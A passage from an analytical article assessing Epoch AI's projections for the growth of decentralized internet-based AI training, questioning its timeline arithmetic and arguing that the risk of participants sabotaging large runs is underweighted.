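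Epoch AI doubts that current growth rates will hold. It looked at the largest pools of computing that volunteers or investors had ever assembled. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in a hundred days. The roughly $30 billion of equipment behind Bitcoin would have been enough to train a leading model of 2025. From these cases, Epoch AI estimates that the networks could grow to between 30 and 3,000 times their present size, which would allow runs with 50 to 5,000 times as much computing, and that the current pace could last three to six years. That duration looks too generous, because at 20-fold a year even a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. Either way, Epoch AI does not expect internet runs to match those of the leading companies this decade.

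The estimate does not account for trust. Epoch AI names trust among the main difficulties of training over the internet and predicts that it won't stop such training from growing, but its supporting note discusses only unreliable and mismatched machines. Growth would also change who has a reason to attack. Few people would spend money on 88 B200 cards to corrupt a model that only matches those of 2023, so the lack of reported sabotage so far is weak evidence about what would happen to a run that rivalled the best commercial models.
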